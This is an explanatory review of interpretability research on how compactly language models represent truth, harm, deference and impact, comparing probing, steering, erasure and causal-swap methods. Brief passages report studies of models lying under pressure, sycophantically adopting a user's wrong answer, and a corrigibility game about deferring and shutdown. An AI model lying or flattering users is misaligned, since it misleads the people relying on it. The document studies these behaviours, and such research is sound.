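# How compactly language models represent truth, harm, deference and impact

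## Epistemic concepts, value-laden concepts and how a model stores either

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To make the prediction, it converts each token into a long list of numbers, then revises that list layer by layer. Any information the model has extracted about the text's meaning must be somewhere in those numbers, and interpretability researchers try to find out where and in what form.

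Language models can correctly classify "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as false and "Mocking a crying child" as cruel, so their internal representations must contain information about falsity and cruelty. It is much less clear how many dimensions each concept takes up. A model might represent falsity with one quantity that is low for every false statement, whether about cities, sums or chemistry. Or it might use one marker for bad geography and another for bad arithmetic, with nothing that all false statements share. Cruelty could also be represented in either way. A concept is compact if a few dimensions are enough to represent it, and there are several ways to measure this.

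### Activations, directions and the tools for finding them

An *activation* is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 8,192 entries, so it is a point in 8,192-dimensional space. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models, computes an update from the current activation and adds it to that activation. The running total is called the *residual stream*.

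In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested which activations affect whether LLaMA-2-13B labels a statement true or false. They ran the model on a prompt that ended with a true statement about Toronto and saved its activations. Then they copied these, one at a time, into a run on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Activations in three places moved it: over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Although the full stop has no meaning of its own, Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that the model stores there whether the whole statement is true.

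A *direction* is an arrow of length one in the space of activations. Multiplying an activation's numbers by the direction's, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives how far the activation lies along the direction. One activation lies some way along thousands of directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, which would score high on "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak". A truth direction, if there is one, is a direction along which the Toronto sentence lies further than the Chicago sentence, and every other true statement lies further than its false counterpart.

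To look for such an arrow, researchers fit a *linear probe*: they collect activations for statements with known labels and choose a weighted sum of the entries that comes out high for true statements and low for false ones. The simplest recipe is the *difference in means*,

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-},$$

where $\mu^{+}$ is the average activation over the true statements and $\mu^{-}$ the average over the false ones. Suppose activations had only two entries, and true statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the first entry carries truth and the second is irrelevant. The more common recipe, logistic regression, picks whatever weights best sort the training examples. Marks and Tegmark point out a weakness in it. If some other feature also varies in the data, and its direction is not at right angles to truth, logistic regression tilts the probe to cancel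 the interference. The tilted probe sorts well but no longer points along truth. In their tests the difference in means sorted about as well and had more influence on what the model went on to output.

*Steering* tests whether a direction influences the output. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. If the model uses the truth direction, adding it at the full stop in the Chicago example should push the answer towards TRUE. Marks and Tegmark used interventions of this kind to get models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. A probe alone cannot show this influence, because an activation can contain information that no later layer uses.

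Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't need labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Each vector in the set is called a *latent*. For the Chicago sentence, we would hope to find a latent for American cities, one for Canada and perhaps one for false claims. People name the latents afterwards by looking at which texts activate them. These names are not fully reliable. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) note in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that a latent is a coordinate of an approximation, not an established concept, and that an SAE cannot reveal anything in the activation that it fails to rebuild.

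### The linear representation hypothesis

All of these tools look for directions, so they all rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that models use directions. The version that made the term popular, from a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Much of the field treats this hypothesis as a fact. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and a large share of the papers it classified assume the hypothesis to justify a method.

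Read strongly, as a claim about all features, the hypothesis is false. Some models lay out the days of the week in a circle, and the numbers in two-digit sums along a spiral. Read weakly, as a claim about some features, it is close to unfalsifiable, since a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want the claim made for one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of data at a time. The feature $y$ counts as linearly represented there if some weights $W$ and offset $b$ keep the average error within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

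$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\text{loss}(W\,\text{emb}(x)+b,\; y(x))\,\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $\text{emb}(x)$ is the activation for input $x$. The claim that later layers use the representation is separate, and testing it requires an intervention.

Whether probes find a linear representation can depend on exactly which concept they test for. Lee and colleagues recall an experiment on a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looks like evidence against a linear representation. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%, so the model did have a direction, but for a slightly different concept. "Truth" and "harm" are much vaguer than the colour of a stone, so failing to find a direction for either is weak evidence that the model lacks one. *The Linear Representation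 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) even calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family".

A model has to represent far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. The usual explanation of how it does this, set out in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), is *superposition*, in which the model stores features as directions that overlap because they are not at right angles. Every direction that researchers recover is therefore slightly mixed with other features. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a direction computed from a finite set of contrasting examples can pick up whatever else varies with the target. If most of the false statements in a dataset mention Canada, the "truth" direction will partly represent mentions of Canada.

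### Where the border runs

An *epistemic* concept, such as truth, correctness or certainty, describes how a statement relates to the facts or the evidence. A *value-laden* concept, such as harm, fairness or the good, describes how something measures up to a standard of what is good or what people owe each other. As a rough test, a concept is value-laden if two people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether it applies. They could disagree about whether a joke at someone's expense was harmless, for example, but not about where Chicago is.

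Even the simplest epistemic concept needs a careful definition. Marks and Tegmark restrict "truth" to the truth or falsehood of factual statements, which leaves out answering questions correctly and following instructions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) separates factual correctness from faithfulness to a given context. If a prompt says that Chicago is in Canada and the model answers accordingly, its answer is faithful to the context but factually wrong.

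Honesty is partly epistemic, because it compares a statement with a belief, and partly value-laden, because it requires the two to match. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), who call honesty a moral virtue, define a lie in *The MASK Benchmark* as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made so that someone will accept it as true. Inaccuracy, by contrast, is a false belief. They take a model's "belief" to be the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, then pressure the model to say something else. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Honesty also depends on somebody being able to read the belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) regards the concept as operationally undefined where researchers have no insight into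 what a system assesses to be true.

Hallucination, by contrast, is a purely epistemic failure, in which the model outputs something false without believing otherwise. The Chicago sentence could be a lie or a hallucination, depending only on the model's state.

Flattery that is also false is harder to detect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked a model science questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and gave an answer. Sometimes the model switched to the user's answer. Probes that they had trained on ordinary true and false statements barely separated these cases from honest ones, in which the user's answer matched the model's own. Their AUROC was about 0.55. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The model agrees with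 the user in both kinds of case, so agreement alone cannot explain the result. The supposed expert may have changed the model's belief, in which case there was no lie to detect. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that might shift a belief for this reason. A probe trained on the flattery cases does separate them, with an AUROC above 0.95, so the activations do differ. It is less certain that they differ because the model represents the answer as false.

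Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on factual truth transferred well to short descriptions of actions followed by the verdict "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". This result supports a notion of truth broad enough to include moral claims. It does not show that truth and morality share a direction, and it leaves open how models represent harm, because whether a verdict is true is a separate question from whether the act is wrong. For example, "This is wrong" is true of mocking a crying child and false of comforting the child. A truth probe should separate those two verdicts, while a harm probe should separate the two acts regardless of the verdict that follows.

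Liga and colleagues provide better evidence that epistemic and value-laden concepts partly overlap inside models. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ only in the words that make one version better than the other, and located the attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) that influence a model's moral verdicts. In 14 models, these heads carried the same or nearly the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for pairs about prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. The ratio was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Much the same heads therefore produce the verdict that a theft is wrong and the verdict that a conclusion is unjustified. However, only 24 of the 107 non-moral pairs were about evidence, and judging an argument to be bad is not the same as registering a statement as false. The models could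 also distinguish the standards. When asked which standard a pair involved, they favoured the same one as the human annotators 81 to 92% of the time.

Deference to human control and low impact on the world fit neither class. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, defines both without a moral term. The setting is a game in which an assistant can act at once, wait for a human to approve, or switch itself off. Deference scores +1 for waiting and −1 for either of the other moves. Impact compares the world after the assistant's move with the world had it done nothing:

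$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{nothing}}[u_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{move}}[u_i]\,\Big| ,$$

where the $u_i$ are $k$ side goals, such as whether the off switch still works. Anyone could compute these scores without an opinion on ethics. But somebody has to choose whom the assistant defers to and which side goals count, and those choices are full of values. Nayebi's own wording wavers on this: the 2025 text calls corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown) an "amoral" target, and in the version published in February 2026 Nayebi has "universally neutral" instead. Deference also differs from truth and harm in being something a model does. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, draw a similar line between concepts, such as truthfulness or morality, and functions, such as lying or power-seeking, and use different prompts to extract each.

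### One core or a cluster of directions

One view is that each concept has a low-dimensional core that covers every case. A probe trained to detect false statements about geography would then also detect false statements about chemistry, and removing one direction would leave the model unable to tell true from false in either subject. A competing view is that a concept is a cluster of partly related directions, so a probe works on cases similar to its training data but fails on very different ones.

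*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) considers directions for the separate "foundations" that moral psychologists distinguish, and describes three ways these directions could be arranged. In the core picture, they collapse into one direction of general moral salience. In the cluster picture, they are distinct but partly aligned, in ways that match known relations between the foundations. The third option is that they are at right angles, with no relation between them.

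Probes cannot easily show whether different kinds of falsehood share one general direction or have a cluster of separate ones. If a probe trained on one kind fails on another, there may be no general direction, but Ying and colleagues object that the probe may simply have missed it. When they trained a single probe on all their kinds of data together, including flattery, it did well on all of them. This does not establish a general direction either, because if each kind of falsehood had its own direction, a probe could add those directions up and score well on every kind. Ying and colleagues allow that their general direction may be such a sum, and they hold that general and specific directions coexist. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) likewise replaces the single direction for truth with a cone, a region that several directions span.

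A core can also be too broad. *Value Entanglement* (2026) finds that some models conflate moral, grammatical and economic value. A direction that responds to kindness, good grammar and high prices is compact, but it is a poor measure of kindness because it also responds to the other two.

### Why a short list of targets appeals

Much of the interest in compactness comes from a worry about relying on "human values", which is a very long list. Some designs for safe AI try to do without it. Nayebi's design has five targets: deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task itself. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights so far apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a lie or acting without approval. Nayebi proves that in the one-round game, the best policy for such an assistant is always to wait for the human.

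The reason for keeping the list short is in a companion paper. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how many messages $N$ agents must exchange before they probably agree, to within $\varepsilon$, on $M$ objectives. With $D$ possible states per task and an allowed failure probability of $\delta$, it is enough to exchange on the order of

$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

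messages. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the first term and multiplies the second by eight. This is an upper limit, but the paper also has a lower bound, which rules out any shortcut once the number of tasks becomes exponentially large.

Nayebi counts objectives, not directions in a model's activations, so a single objective such as truthfulness could still be spread over hundreds of directions. The hope is that a target the model already represents simply would be easier to teach and to check with a probe. Easier teaching would matter because, in Nayebi's one-round result, the bound on the probability of a safety failure grows in proportion to the error in the learned scores. That error is the largest in any situation, whereas researchers usually grade probes on averages. In Ying and colleagues' tests, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts, but a guarantee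 like Nayebi's would depend on cases like flattery, where probes of that kind were close to guessing.

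## What compact means and how it is measured

Researchers have roughly ten ways to measure how compact a concept is. For the same concept in the same model, one method can return a single dimension and another more than thirty. Neither number is usually a mistake, because the methods count different things. Some return "one" for almost any concept, so a finding such as "truth is one direction in this model" means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

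### A toy model with two truth directions

The methods are easiest to tell apart on a made-up model whose structure is no mystery. Suppose it handles only geography and chemistry, and two numbers in its activation hold everything it has on truth:

| Statement | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| True, geography | 1 | 0 |
| False, geography | −1 | 0 |
| True, chemistry | 0 | 1 |
| False, chemistry | 0 | −1 |

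Another part of the activation encodes the statement's topic. The model's answer depends only on the sign of the first number for a geography statement, and only on the sign of the second for a chemistry statement. Truth takes up two dimensions here, so a good count should be two.

The difference in means gives a count of one dimension. In the toy model, true statements average (0.5, 0.5) and false ones (−0.5, −0.5), so the difference is (1, 1), a direction halfway between the two axes. Subtracting one average from another always gives a single vector, however many dimensions the concept occupies, so the result can't show that the concept has only one direction. This direction is still a perfect probe in the toy model, because every true statement lies at +0.71 along it and every false one at −0.71.

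Steering also cannot show how many dimensions a model uses. Adding (2, 2) to a false geography statement moves it from (−1, 0) to (1, 2), and the model classifies it as true. Adding the same vector works for chemistry statements too, so one direction steers both subjects even though the model represents truth along a separate dimension for each. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) study how 11 models represent the correctness of an answer. Adding their correctness direction changed one model's error rate by nine percentage points, while adding a random direction hardly changed it. They conclude that the direction takes part in producing the answer, but that the experiment does not show how many dimensions do.

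Failed steering is also weak evidence that a concept needs several dimensions. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a single useful direction often exists even for concepts that look hard to steer, but works only at certain layers and strengths that vary by concept. Many evaluations use the same layer for every concept, so a concept that fails may just need a different layer.

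### Erasing a concept

A concept may have more than one dimension even if removing a single direction leaves every linear probe at chance, so concept erasure may not be the stricter test it appears to be.

The older procedure is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020). The researcher trains a linear classifier with weights $w$, then removes from every activation the part that lies along $w$:

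$$x \;\leftarrow\; x - \frac{w\,(w^{\top}x)}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}} .$$

A new classifier can often still recover the concept from what remains. The researcher then removes that classifier's direction too, and repeats the process until no new classifier beats chance. Each round removes one dimension, so the number of rounds seems to show how many dimensions the concept occupies.

But the number of rounds depends heavily on which direction the classifier picks. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection removing the difference in means hid gender in word embeddings from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Cho and colleagues' results show the same mismatch inside a language model, Qwen2-7B. Removing one direction with an erasure method called RLACE lowered the AUROC for correctness from 0.91 to 0.51, while 32 rounds of INLP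 lowered it only to 0.75. Treating the number of directions removed as a dimension count would therefore give one dimension with RLACE and more than 32 with INLP.

A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) explains why one direction can be enough. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. One half of the proof is short. The average of a linear score over a class equals the score of the class's average activation, and under the usual (convex) loss functions, any spread around that average can only make the loss worse. If the averages coincide, a linear classifier therefore has nothing to exploit. The eraser only has to make the averages equal, and the LEACE formula does so with the smallest possible change to the activations:

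$$r(x) = x - W^{+}P\,W\,\big(x-\mathbb{E}[x]\big).$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. That part is a single direction for a yes-or-no concept and at most $c-1$ directions for a concept with $c$ categories. The number of directions LEACE removes therefore depends on how many categories the researcher chose and need not reflect how the model works.

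In the toy model, LEACE removes the direction (1, 1). True geography and false chemistry statements both move to (0.5, −0.5), while false geography and true chemistry statements both move to (−0.5, 0.5). A probe for truth over all four kinds is now at chance, so the erasure succeeded by its own standard. But it left the model's mechanism in place. The first number is still positive for true geography statements and negative for false ones, and the second number does the same for chemistry, so the model still answers every question correctly.

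This also happens with real data. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube from chest X-ray embeddings. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube. They also point out that, by construction, a linear probe falls to chance on the data used to fit LEACE. On fresh data, a fall to chance shows that the estimated averages carry over, but not how many dimensions the information occupied.

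### Swapping dimensions between inputs

An *interchange intervention* runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies part of the source's activation into the base run. Marks and Tegmark copied whole activations from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt, but counting dimensions requires copying only part of an activation.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, copies only $k$ dimensions and uses gradient descent to find which $k$ work best:

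$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + RR^{\top}\big(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The matrix $R$ has $k$ columns, all of length one and at right angles to each other. Everything outside those $k$ dimensions stays as the base input left it. The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the source's value of the concept calls for. The causal rank is the smallest $k$ that reaches a chosen accuracy $\tau$:

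$$\text{causal rank} = \min\Big\{k : \max_{R}\, \text{IIA}(R) \ge \tau\Big\}.$$

This gives the right answer in the toy model. If the base is a false geography statement and the source is a true one, swapping along a single direction $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ changes the first number from −1 to $-1+2\cos^2\theta$, which is positive only if $\cos^2\theta$ exceeds one half. The same swap in chemistry needs $\sin^2\theta$ to exceed one half. The two squares add up to one, so they can't both exceed one half, and no single direction can flip the answer in both subjects. Swapping both dimensions flips every answer, so the causal rank is two.

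Steering did not reveal this because the researcher chooses the size of the push, and a large enough push overrides the values in the other dimensions. In a swap, a real input sets the size of the change. The other dimensions keep their old values, and if they affect the answer, they limit how much it changes. Cho and colleagues similarly say that, of steering, erasure and DAS, only DAS bounds the rank.

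The choice of $\tau$ can change the causal rank considerably. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to detect when two pairs of objects are either both matching pairs or both non-matching pairs. Swapping one dimension per pair gave an accuracy of 0.88, two gave 0.97 and eight gave 1.00. The causal rank is therefore two if 95% accuracy is enough, and may be as high as eight if accuracy must be perfect. The best match with individual neurons reached only 0.73, so a search limited to neurons would have missed much of the structure. The original method requires a separate search for each $k$. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces these searches with one that learns a mask along with the rotation.

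Any causal rank is an upper bound. A successful swap of $k$ dimensions proves that $k$ are enough for the tested inputs and layer, but when a search with fewer dimensions fails, gradient descent may have missed a smaller set that works. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), the hypothesis behind DAS is that the rotated activation splits into one subspace per variable and a remainder with no effect on behaviour. Testing some inputs can support the claim that the remainder has no effect, but can't establish it for all inputs.

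A successful swap also doesn't show what the dimensions represent. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace of BERT, an older language model, that seemed to hold whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Swapping it changed the model's answers as predicted every time. A second search then split the same subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity, so the model had stored the two words there and not the relation between them.

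A search through enough dimensions can find a way to manipulate a network that has learned nothing. Distributed alignment search (DAS) could not manipulate small untrained networks, but it began to succeed when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so a low causal rank is much more convincing when reported alongside the same search on an untrained model.

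The best-known causal rank for truth, at most five dimensions, comes from Cho and colleagues, who ran DAS on stored activations. Their swaps had to flip the prediction of a trained classifier rather than the model's own answer. If that classifier is linear, swapping the one direction it uses will always flip its prediction. The bound therefore applies to the classifier, and the model's own answers could depend on more dimensions.

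### How many dimensions a probe can use

Many claims that a concept is low-dimensional rest on partial least squares (PLS). This method first finds the direction along which the activations vary most closely with the label $y$:

$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1}\ \text{Cov}\big(w^{\top}x,\; y\big).$$

It then subtracts what that direction accounts for and finds the next one. The researcher fits a probe inside the first $k$ directions, scores it on fresh data and repeats for larger $k$. The $k$ with the best score is the concept's supervised dimension. In Cho and colleagues' main sweep, the supervised dimension was between 2 and 8 for every model, and scores fell as they added more directions.

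For a two-class label, the first PLS direction is the difference in means. Later directions mostly help the probe cancel unrelated signals. Suppose one entry of the activation holds truth plus an unrelated signal, and another entry holds only the unrelated signal. The difference in means points along the first entry, and a probe that reads only that entry makes mistakes. A second dimension lets the probe subtract the unrelated signal and score perfectly. PLS then returns two dimensions, although truth appears in only one entry.

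PLS can also return too few directions. In the toy model, the direction (1, 1) separates true from false perfectly. A second direction adds nothing, so PLS stops at one, even though the causal rank is two. The supervised dimension is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the causal rank.

Cho and colleagues take the falling scores at higher $k$ as evidence that correctness is not spread over many directions, because if it were, extra dimensions would not lower the score. But scores can fall for a spread-out concept too. With a fixed number of labels, later directions increasingly fit accidents of the training sample, which can lower the score once the remaining signal is weaker than the noise. The $k$ with the highest score is also unstable. For one model on one dataset of common misconceptions, it was 5 in the main sweep and 12 under a simpler protocol, where the scores for 8 and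 12 dimensions (0.924 and 0.929) were within the margin of error of each other.

### How many labels a probe needs

Another sense of "compact" is that a concept is quick to learn. The measure is the smallest number of labelled examples $N$ with which a probe gets its error below a chosen level:

$$N(\varepsilon) = \min\{N : \text{error}(N) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

For someone who has to build a detector, this may be the most useful number of all. As a measure of dimension it's poor. Let $\delta$ be the true difference in means and $T$ the total variance of activations within a class, summed over all dimensions. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the estimated direction reaches a cosine of about $s$ with the true one when

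$$N \approx \frac{4T}{\lVert\delta\rVert^{2}}\cdot\frac{s^{2}}{1-s^{2}} .$$

The formula depends on how far apart the two classes are relative to the noise around them, not on how many dimensions the concept occupies. A concept with a strong signal in ten dimensions can therefore need fewer labels than one with a weak signal in a single dimension.

The way researchers report label counts can also make a concept look more compact than it is. Cho and colleagues write that on GPT-2, an early and small model, 25 labels recover 90% of the full-data AUROC, with a score of 0.69. But guessing already scores 0.5, so 25 labels recovered only about 70% of the improvement over guessing.

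### Comparing directions for parts of a concept

"Harm" covers violence, fraud, humiliation and much else. A single probe for all of it cannot show whether the model treats these as one thing. A researcher can instead fit a separate probe for each sub-concept, scale each probe's weights to length one, and compare the resulting directions. With $k$ directions $\hat w_1,\dots,\hat w_k$, the mean cosine is

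$$\bar c = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\hat w_i^{\top}\hat w_j .$$

It is 1 if all the directions coincide and 0 if, on average, they have nothing in common. (Mahalanobis similarity is a variant that weights each dimension by how much the activations vary along it.)

The effective dimensionality comes from a principal component analysis (PCA) of the same directions. PCA finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next, and so on. If $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the amounts of variance along these axes, the effective dimensionality is the smallest $m$ for which

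$$\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_m}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k} \ge 0.9 .$$

Standard PCA first subtracts the average vector (mean-centring), which can hide a direction that all the vectors share. For example, if six unit vectors each have cosine $c$ with every other, PCA without centring finds one axis along their average that accounts for $1+5c$ of the total squared length of 6, and five more axes that account for $1-c$ each. Centring removes the shared axis and leaves the other five.

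| Cosine between directions | Share on the first axis, uncentred | Dimensions for 90%, uncentred | Dimensions for 90%, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.25 / 6 = 37.5% | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 / 6 = 91.7% | 1 | 5 |

When the six directions have a cosine of 0.9 with one another, they lie almost along a single axis, and the uncentred analysis gives one dimension. The centred analysis gives five in both cases, because it removes the shared axis and measures the spread of what remains. The remainders span five dimensions however small they are.

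*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* uses the centred version for its six moral foundations and finds five dimensions at every layer. It notes that five is the maximum for six centred directions and that random directions reach it too. The count was already five before training. The example above shows that, for equally spaced directions, a count of five doesn't rule out a collapse onto one direction, although the paper says it does. The evidence against a collapse has to come from the mean cosine of about 0.26 or from the uncentred share of the first axis, which gives the same information because it equals $[1+(k-1)\bar c\,]/k$.

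The mean cosine needs its own controls, which the same paper provides. It fitted probes for six concepts with little in common, such as tense, sentiment and topic. The mean cosine was 0.013 when each concept had its own matched set of neutral sentences, but 0.53 when all six shared one set of 40 neutral statements. A difference-in-means direction is the concept's average minus the neutral average, so sharing a neutral set gives all the directions a common term. If these averages are equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine between any two directions is exactly 0.5, even though the concepts are unrelated. A study that contrasts ten kinds of harm with one pool of harmless text would therefore find a "shared harm direction" whether or not the model has one.

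The cosine also depends on how the directions are computed. For the same moral foundations, the mean cosine was 0.41 using the difference in means and 0.22 using probe weights. Noise pulls cosines towards zero, and each of these probes had 2,049 parameters but only 64 training examples. The paper checked for this by refitting every probe on 200 random resamples of its data, and relied mainly on layers where the direction changed little.

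A related measure skips probes and looks at how the activations themselves spread out. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, pool activations from both ends of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment, and compute the *conceptor quota*:

$$q = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j+\alpha^{-2}} .$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the strength of the activations along their $j$-th principal direction, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\alpha$ is a setting the researcher chooses. A strong direction counts as nearly 1 and a weak one as nearly 0, so $qd$ is a soft count of the strong directions that needs no 90% cut-off. The quota was a good indicator of which layers probes work best on. On one model, its correlation with probe AUROC across layers was between 0.84 and 0.96 on five of six test sets, while the share of variance on the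 top ten components hardly correlated with AUROC.

The quota overstates the number of dimensions a concept has, though. For sentiment in two Gemma models, the top ten directions of the pooled activations contained at least 95% of the difference in means. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues say the conceptor also retains style, context and whatever else tends to occur alongside the concept, and they consider this an advantage over a single vector, which loses that information. It may be an advantage for steering, but it makes a concept look less compact when its example sentences vary more in style.

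### Directions that turn with the question

Even a single, undivided concept can have a direction that depends on the context. To measure this, Robertson and colleagues had a language model write five pairs of opposed prompts for each of 20 concepts, such as apathy or a habit of bringing up cooking. They combined every pair with 100 questions. Each combination gives one difference vector, the activation at the end of the prompt that asks for the trait minus the activation at the end of its opposite. *Alignment* is the average cosine over all pairs of these $N = 500$ vectors, scaled to length one:

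$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\hat v_i^{\top}\hat v_j .$$

Low alignment can have two causes. The five prompt pairs may disagree about the same question, which suggests badly written prompts. Or they may agree on each question while the direction turns from one question to the next, which looks more like a property of the concept. Let $\gamma$ be the average cosine between vectors for the same question and $\lambda$ the average between vectors for different questions. Then

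$$\mathcal{A} = w_W\,\gamma + w_C\,\lambda ,\qquad \mathcal{G} = \frac{\gamma}{\mathcal{A}} ,$$

where $w_W$ and $w_C$ are the shares of the two types of pair, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the *concept granularity*. With five prompt pairs and 100 questions, only 0.8% of the pairs share a question, so alignment is almost entirely agreement across questions.

For a small example, take two questions with two prompts each. The two directions for a question agree exactly, and the directions for different questions lie 60 degrees apart. Of the six pairs of vectors, two have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of 0.5:

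$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{2\times 1 + 4\times 0.5}{6} \approx 0.67, \qquad \mathcal{G} = \frac{1}{0.67} \approx 1.5 .$$

The same four vectors can be assigned differently, so that the first prompt gives one direction on both questions and the second prompt gives the other. They are just as spread out as before, and alignment is still 0.67. But vectors for the same question now have a cosine of only 0.5, so granularity falls to 0.75.

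A granularity below 1 therefore means that directions differ more between prompts than between questions, not that they are close together. A value of exactly 1 doesn't show that they are close together either, because a concept whose vectors all have a cosine of 0.1 with each other also scores 1. Granularity is a ratio, so it is hard to interpret without alignment. It also becomes unstable as alignment approaches zero, and it depends on the design of the study. If the example had five prompts and 100 questions, with every question 60 degrees from every other, granularity would be about 2.0 instead of 1.5.

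When Robertson and colleagues searched only the 15 layers with the highest alignment, they needed an average of 8.2 trials to come within 5% of the best steering result, down from 13.7. Concepts with higher granularity tended to reach lower steering scores even after a long search, but the correlation was moderate (−0.46), so granularity leaves most of the differences in score between concepts unexplained.

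### How many latents a concept needs

The last measure is the number of SAE latents needed to predict the label well. The researcher ranks the latents by how well each predicts the label, fits probes on the top $m$, and finds the smallest $m$ for which the probe performs within a chosen margin of one fitted on the full activation. If one latent is enough, the concept is unusually easy to inspect, because anyone can look up the texts that activate that latent.

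A concept can be a single direction and still need hundreds of SAE latents, because a direction the SAE hasn't learned has to be represented as a sum of many that it has. In GPT-2, Cho and colleagues checked 24,576 latents and found 307 that correlated significantly with correctness. The best latent explained less than 6% of the variance, while a linear probe explained more than 35%. They conclude that the signal is spread over many latents, although PLS found it in three dimensions in the same model. Part of the gap may come from the choice of layer, since the SAE covered layer 6 and probes for correctness worked best at layer 11. A different SAE for the same layer could also give a different count, because the count depends on both the model and the SAE.

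### What each measure can and cannot show

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | That the two classes have different averages | How many dimensions the concept has, since it always returns one |
| Steering | That a direction influences the output | That no other direction does; failure may reflect the wrong layer or strength |
| INLP rounds | How many classifier directions must go before probes fail | The number of dimensions; one well-chosen projection can replace 35 rounds |
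| LEACE | How to hide a concept from linear probes with the least change | The model's causal rank, since one direction is enough for any yes-or-no label |
| Causal rank by DAS | An upper bound on the dimensions that carry a behaviour, at one layer and for the inputs tested | What those dimensions represent, or that fewer would fail |
| Supervised dimension by PLS | How many dimensions help a probe, given the labels available | How many the model uses; it can be too high or too low |
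| Labels needed | How cheaply someone can build a detector | Dimension; it depends on the strength of the signal relative to the noise |
| Mean cosine | Whether sub-concepts share a component | Whether the component belongs to the concept, unless there are matched controls |
| Effective dimensionality | Without centring, whether directions collapse onto a few axes | With centring, a collapse onto one shared axis |
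| Conceptor quota | At which layers probes are likely to work | The dimensions of the concept apart from style and topic |
| Alignment | Whether a concept's direction is stable over prompts and questions | Which of the two causes the disagreement |
| Granularity | Whether the direction turns more between questions than between prompts | How tightly the directions are packed |
| SAE latents needed | Whether a few latents with readable names suffice | Whether the concept is one direction outside the SAE's set |

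## How models represent truth

Language models represent the truth of short statements about familiar facts in only a few dimensions, and one direction captures most of the difference between true and false. The same direction often fails to separate true from false in other material. Part of this failure comes from how researchers train their probes, and the rest seems to come from the models themselves, which represent a false answer that pleases a user quite differently from an ordinary false statement.

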